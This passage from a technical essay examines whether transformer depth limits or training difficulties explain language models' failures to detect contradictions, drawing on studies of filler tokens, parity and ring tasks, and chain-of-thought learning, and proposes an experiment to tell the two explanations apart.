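*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. Some newer models do gain. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models had to answer mathematics problems without reasoning first, either directly after the problem or after a line of filler that counted up from 1. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.2% to 51.0%. It solved 90.6% with reasoning, so filler closed about an eighth of the gap. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers. On arithmetic problems, GPT-5.2 gained too little to distinguish from chance, and Gemini 3 Pro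 dropped from 53.2% to 31.8%.

The small gain from filler and the large one from reasoning match the theory's predictions. But the problems were mathematical, and the gains may come entirely from arithmetic. Filler may also help for a reason unrelated to the number of steps. Repeating the problem five times helped Opus 4.5 as much as filler did, perhaps because a position cannot attend to later text, so the network can process each sentence with access to the whole problem only from the second copy onward. London and Kanade found a similar bottleneck in their parity experiments. When they let every position attend to the whole string, accuracy without filler stayed nearly perfect until the strings reached 200 bits, instead of falling to chance by 100.

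### Contradictions that need no depth

ChatGPT's two birth years for William Freeman, the planted conflicts about joint and separate filing, and the errors the story checker reports are all contradictions between two claims. Once the claims are in a common form, finding such a contradiction is an AC0 problem, so the TC0 bound cannot explain why a model misses one. This is still true when finding the contradiction takes an addition, as with "She was born in 1955" and "She turned thirty in 1990", because constant-depth circuits can add two numbers.

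The bound is even less relevant to Freeman's two birth years. ChatGPT wrote the second version without the first in its context, so it could not have compared them however many layers it had.

This argument covers only the contradictions that researchers have counted. Their methods favour pairs, so models may produce global contradictions that nobody records. The argument also holds only if the network can put the claims in a common form. Recognizing that "the couple separated in May" conflicts with "they celebrated their anniversary at home in June" requires knowledge of the world and of what the writer meant, and the theorems don't show whether a network has learned that.

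### Other causes

Random sampling can explain many disagreements between separate answers. Suppose a model gives one birth year a probability of 90% and another 10%, and samples its answer from those probabilities. Two independent answers then differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, even though the model strongly favors one year. Running the model at temperature zero, so that it always takes the most probable token, removes most of this variation but does not stop the model from missing contradictions. Islam and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, and Sadowski and Chudziak did so wherever the provider allowed it.

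Training may do little to make a model consistent. A model that learns to predict text learns to imitate many writers who disagree with each other, and rewarding it for one correct answer doesn't compare that answer with its others. In the tax experiment, GPT-5 mini calculated a tax of $6,621 for Alice although the text said both that she and Bob filed jointly and that they filed separately. When asked in a separate request to check the same text, it identified this conflict. The weights and the facts were the same, so the model could detect the conflict but did not act on it when its task was to calculate. This is indirect evidence about training. A direct test would train two copies of a model, reward only one of them for consistency, and compare the results.

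*Unclear wording* accounts for some apparent failures, such as those about dependants in the tax cases. In the experiment by Islam and colleagues, even the answer "True" is defensible, because contradictory premises imply every statement in classical logic. Depth probably doesn't explain the near-zero scores in that experiment, because the statement the text denied was only two steps from the given fact.

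*Failure to retrieve* an earlier claim looks much like a failure of reasoning. Islam and colleagues also kept a consistent chain at four steps and added irrelevant rules. Most models were unaffected, but DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% with 64 extra rules, and three smaller models fell to 80% with 128. Since the chain was no longer, the extra text must have caused the errors. The position of the denial also mattered. Four small reasoning models recognized an average of 78% of contradictions when it came at the end of the premises and 45% when it came at the beginning, although the logic was identical. Two larger models did better with the denial at the beginning, and each figure for a single model comes from only 20 trials. Retrieval is probably a more serious problem in long stories, where conflicting dates were thousands of words apart.

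### What a transformer can express and what training finds

The theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights, improves them in small steps, and may never reach suitable ones, even for a problem well inside TC0.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, trained transformers to decide whether two points are on the same ring, given a list of links that joins 2n points into either one ring or two rings of n points each. Checking same/different claims for contradictions can require solving the same problem when the claims may form several rings. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more in 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new examples. The training needed grew roughly exponentially with n for networks of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters.

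The task is hard to learn because any n − 1 links look the same whether there is one ring or two, so training can't start from even a weak correlation between a few links and the answer. Abbe and colleagues define the *globality degree* of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of every token in the input, carry at least 1/nᶜ bits of information about the answer, for some constant c. They conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if this number stays constant as the input grows. They call this obstacle the globality barrier (the locality barrier in an earlier version) and prove that it exists for a variant of the task with one or three rings.

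The proof by Abbe and colleagues covers every transformer of polynomial size, including those with enough layers to solve the problem, so more depth does not remove the barrier. In tests, though, the barrier looks just like a depth limit, because accuracy without written reasoning collapses as the chain gets longer. Abbe and colleagues also show how a network can appear to have learned the task. When they drew 24 links at random among 24 points, a transformer soon exceeded 80% accuracy, apparently by counting how many links each point had.

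Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give another explanation for why transformers struggle with parity. The *average sensitivity* of a yes/no function is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. It is n for the parity of n bits, about √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. A ring of same/different claims is as sensitive as parity, because changing any one claim changes whether the ring is consistent.

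For a transformer that outputs +1 or −1, Hahn and Rofin prove that a tiny random change to the weights changes the output on long inputs by an average squared amount of at least

(average sensitivity) / n,

minus a term that shrinks quickly as the network gets wider. For parity, this is close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated, and almost all nearby weights are useless on long inputs. Training is unlikely to find such a point, and a network that lands slightly off it on short strings will fail on longer ones. In their experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, solutions for parity became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer, while those for majority hardly changed. The theorem describes the limit of very long inputs and the surroundings of a solution, not the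 course of training itself, and it covers networks in which every position can attend to the whole text.

Parity is in TC0, so the TC0 bound does not explain these failures. The measurements are therefore hard to interpret, because a model that does badly on long chains in one pass may have too few layers, or it may have enough but never have learned to use them.

### When training produces a correct chain of thought

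Writing out the steps makes such problems easier to learn as well as easier to compute. When a network finds the parity of a string bit by bit, it only has to combine the last result with one new bit at each step. Hahn and Rofin found that this solution stays robust even at about 300 bits. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers easily learned the ring task when the training examples followed the ring one point at a time. But transformers trained on paths of 6 steps failed on paths of 12, unless they had access only to the question and their current point at each step.

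These networks were trained on correct chains of thought. Reasoning models often learn from a reward for the final answer alone, and the results then depend on the initial weights and the training data. Abbe and colleagues prove, for their variant of the ring task, that a network with random initial weights gains nothing from writing intermediate steps if it isn't shown what those steps should be. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer network with simplified attention that already has a slight preference for following links forwards. Its task is to name the last point of the chain that contains a given point. They prove that the network learns to follow the chain step by step if enough of its training examples start near the end. If every example starts far from the end, the network barely changes even after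 exponentially long training.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others, rewarding correct final answers and the right format. Training on only the hardest problems, at level 15, resulted in 52.9% accuracy on them, while training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 resulted in 96.2%. Even a mixture that stopped at level 10 reached 91.6%, so the model had learned a method that carried over to harder problems.

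How well a learned method works on longer problems also depends on the task. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track a state step by step, including on a problem complete for NC1. If only one action leads from any given state to any other, the network can handle much longer problems than it saw in training. Tracking one cup through shuffles of five cups is harder, because 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move a cup from one given place to another. Irrelevant shuffles then draw attention away from the relevant one, and the network can handle problems only a constant factor longer than those in its training. They also prove that the network can extend this range by training on its own solutions and doubling the problem length at each stage.

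None of these experiments trained a model to judge consistency, but they suggest why a reasoning model might check short arguments well and long ones badly. Its method may be correct while its attention fails to pick out the right claim from a long list.

### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that depth limits are already visible when models answer immediately. The shuffle experiments are the best evidence for this, and the small gains from filler in mathematics are also consistent with it. A general-purpose model must also use some of its layers to interpret the sentences, so it may run out of depth much earlier than a network trained only on shuffles.

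The other interpretation is that depth limits don't matter at the lengths people use today. Most of the contradictions that studies have counted are between two statements. Large models have enough layers, in principle, to check before/after claims about more than a hundred events in one pass, and many now reason before answering. The failures on long chains may come from training, since transformers also fail on parity even though they have enough depth to compute it.

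The second reading is much better supported for the published rates of self-contradiction. It is unclear which reading is right for immediate verdicts on long chains, because nobody has compared a claim type that is inside TC0 but hard to learn with one that is probably outside TC0.

### An experiment that would separate them

Such a comparison needs sets of claims that differ in complexity class but not in length. Suppose every set has 64 claims, padded with neutral sentences to the same number of tokens, and the question is always whether all the claims can be true together. Five types would be enough:

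- plain assertions and denials;
- one ring of same/different claims, listed in order, with plain statements about other people making up the rest;
- before/after claims in random order;
- if-then rules with two conditions each;
- general clauses about 15 statements, close to the ratio at which consistency is hardest to predict.

The ring, the before/after claims and the if-then rules would each have three versions, with contradictions that involve a chain of 4, 16 or 32 steps. The other two types would have one version each, making 11 kinds of puzzle.

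Each inconsistent set of claims needs a consistent twin that a model cannot tell apart from it by counting. For before/after claims, the inconsistent set could describe a cycle and a separate line of events, while its twin describes one long line. Both sets would have 65 events, with exactly one that has nothing before it and exactly one that has nothing after it. As in Zhang and colleagues' test, a model should get credit only if it judges both sets correctly.

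Each model would answer every question three times, once immediately, once after filler, and once after written reasoning, always at temperature zero. The models should come from one open-weight family and have different numbers of layers. Too much filler can lower accuracy, so the experimenters should choose its length using separate puzzles.

A thousand pairs of each kind would be enough. Suppose filler changes the result for 20% of the pairs and raises the score by five percentage points. To have a 90% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs

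(1.96√0.2 + 1.28√(0.2 − 0.05²))² / 0.05² ≈ 836 pairs.

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error for a single score is at most about three points. The whole experiment would take 66,000 answers per model. The filler study detected its six-point gain with 907 problems.

The table gives the predictions for models that answer at once.

| Claims | Class | If depth limits are already visible | If depth is irrelevant at this length |
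|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertions and denials | AC0 | High scores | High scores |
| Ordered ring | TC0 | High scores at every chain length | Scores fall with chain length as much as for before/after claims, or stay high for both |
| Before/after claims | NL | Scores fall with chain length, and each doubling takes a fixed number of extra layers | The same pattern as for the ring, with no regular gain from extra layers |
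| If-then rules | P | Scores fall faster than for before/after claims | Scores fall no faster than for before/after claims |
| General clauses | NP | Close to guessing | No firm prediction |

The comparison between the ring and the before/after claims matters most. Both require the model to take account of a long chain, but a single pass has enough depth for an ordered ring of any length. Written reasoning should therefore raise scores much more on the before/after claims than on the ring if depth is the limit, and by about the same amount on both if learning is the problem.

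Filler is a weaker test because Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding paths uses n³ filler tokens for n points, or about 275,000 for 65 events, so a few hundred might not help even a network with enough layers. But a clear gain from filler would suggest that the network had lacked room for parallel work rather than depth.

If scores fall on both the ring and the before/after claims, the experimenters could train the same networks further on short chains of both types and gradually lengthen them. A network that then succeeds without added layers already had enough depth. If it learns the ring but only deeper networks learn the before/after claims, that would be the first good evidence that depth limits what a language model can check in one pass.
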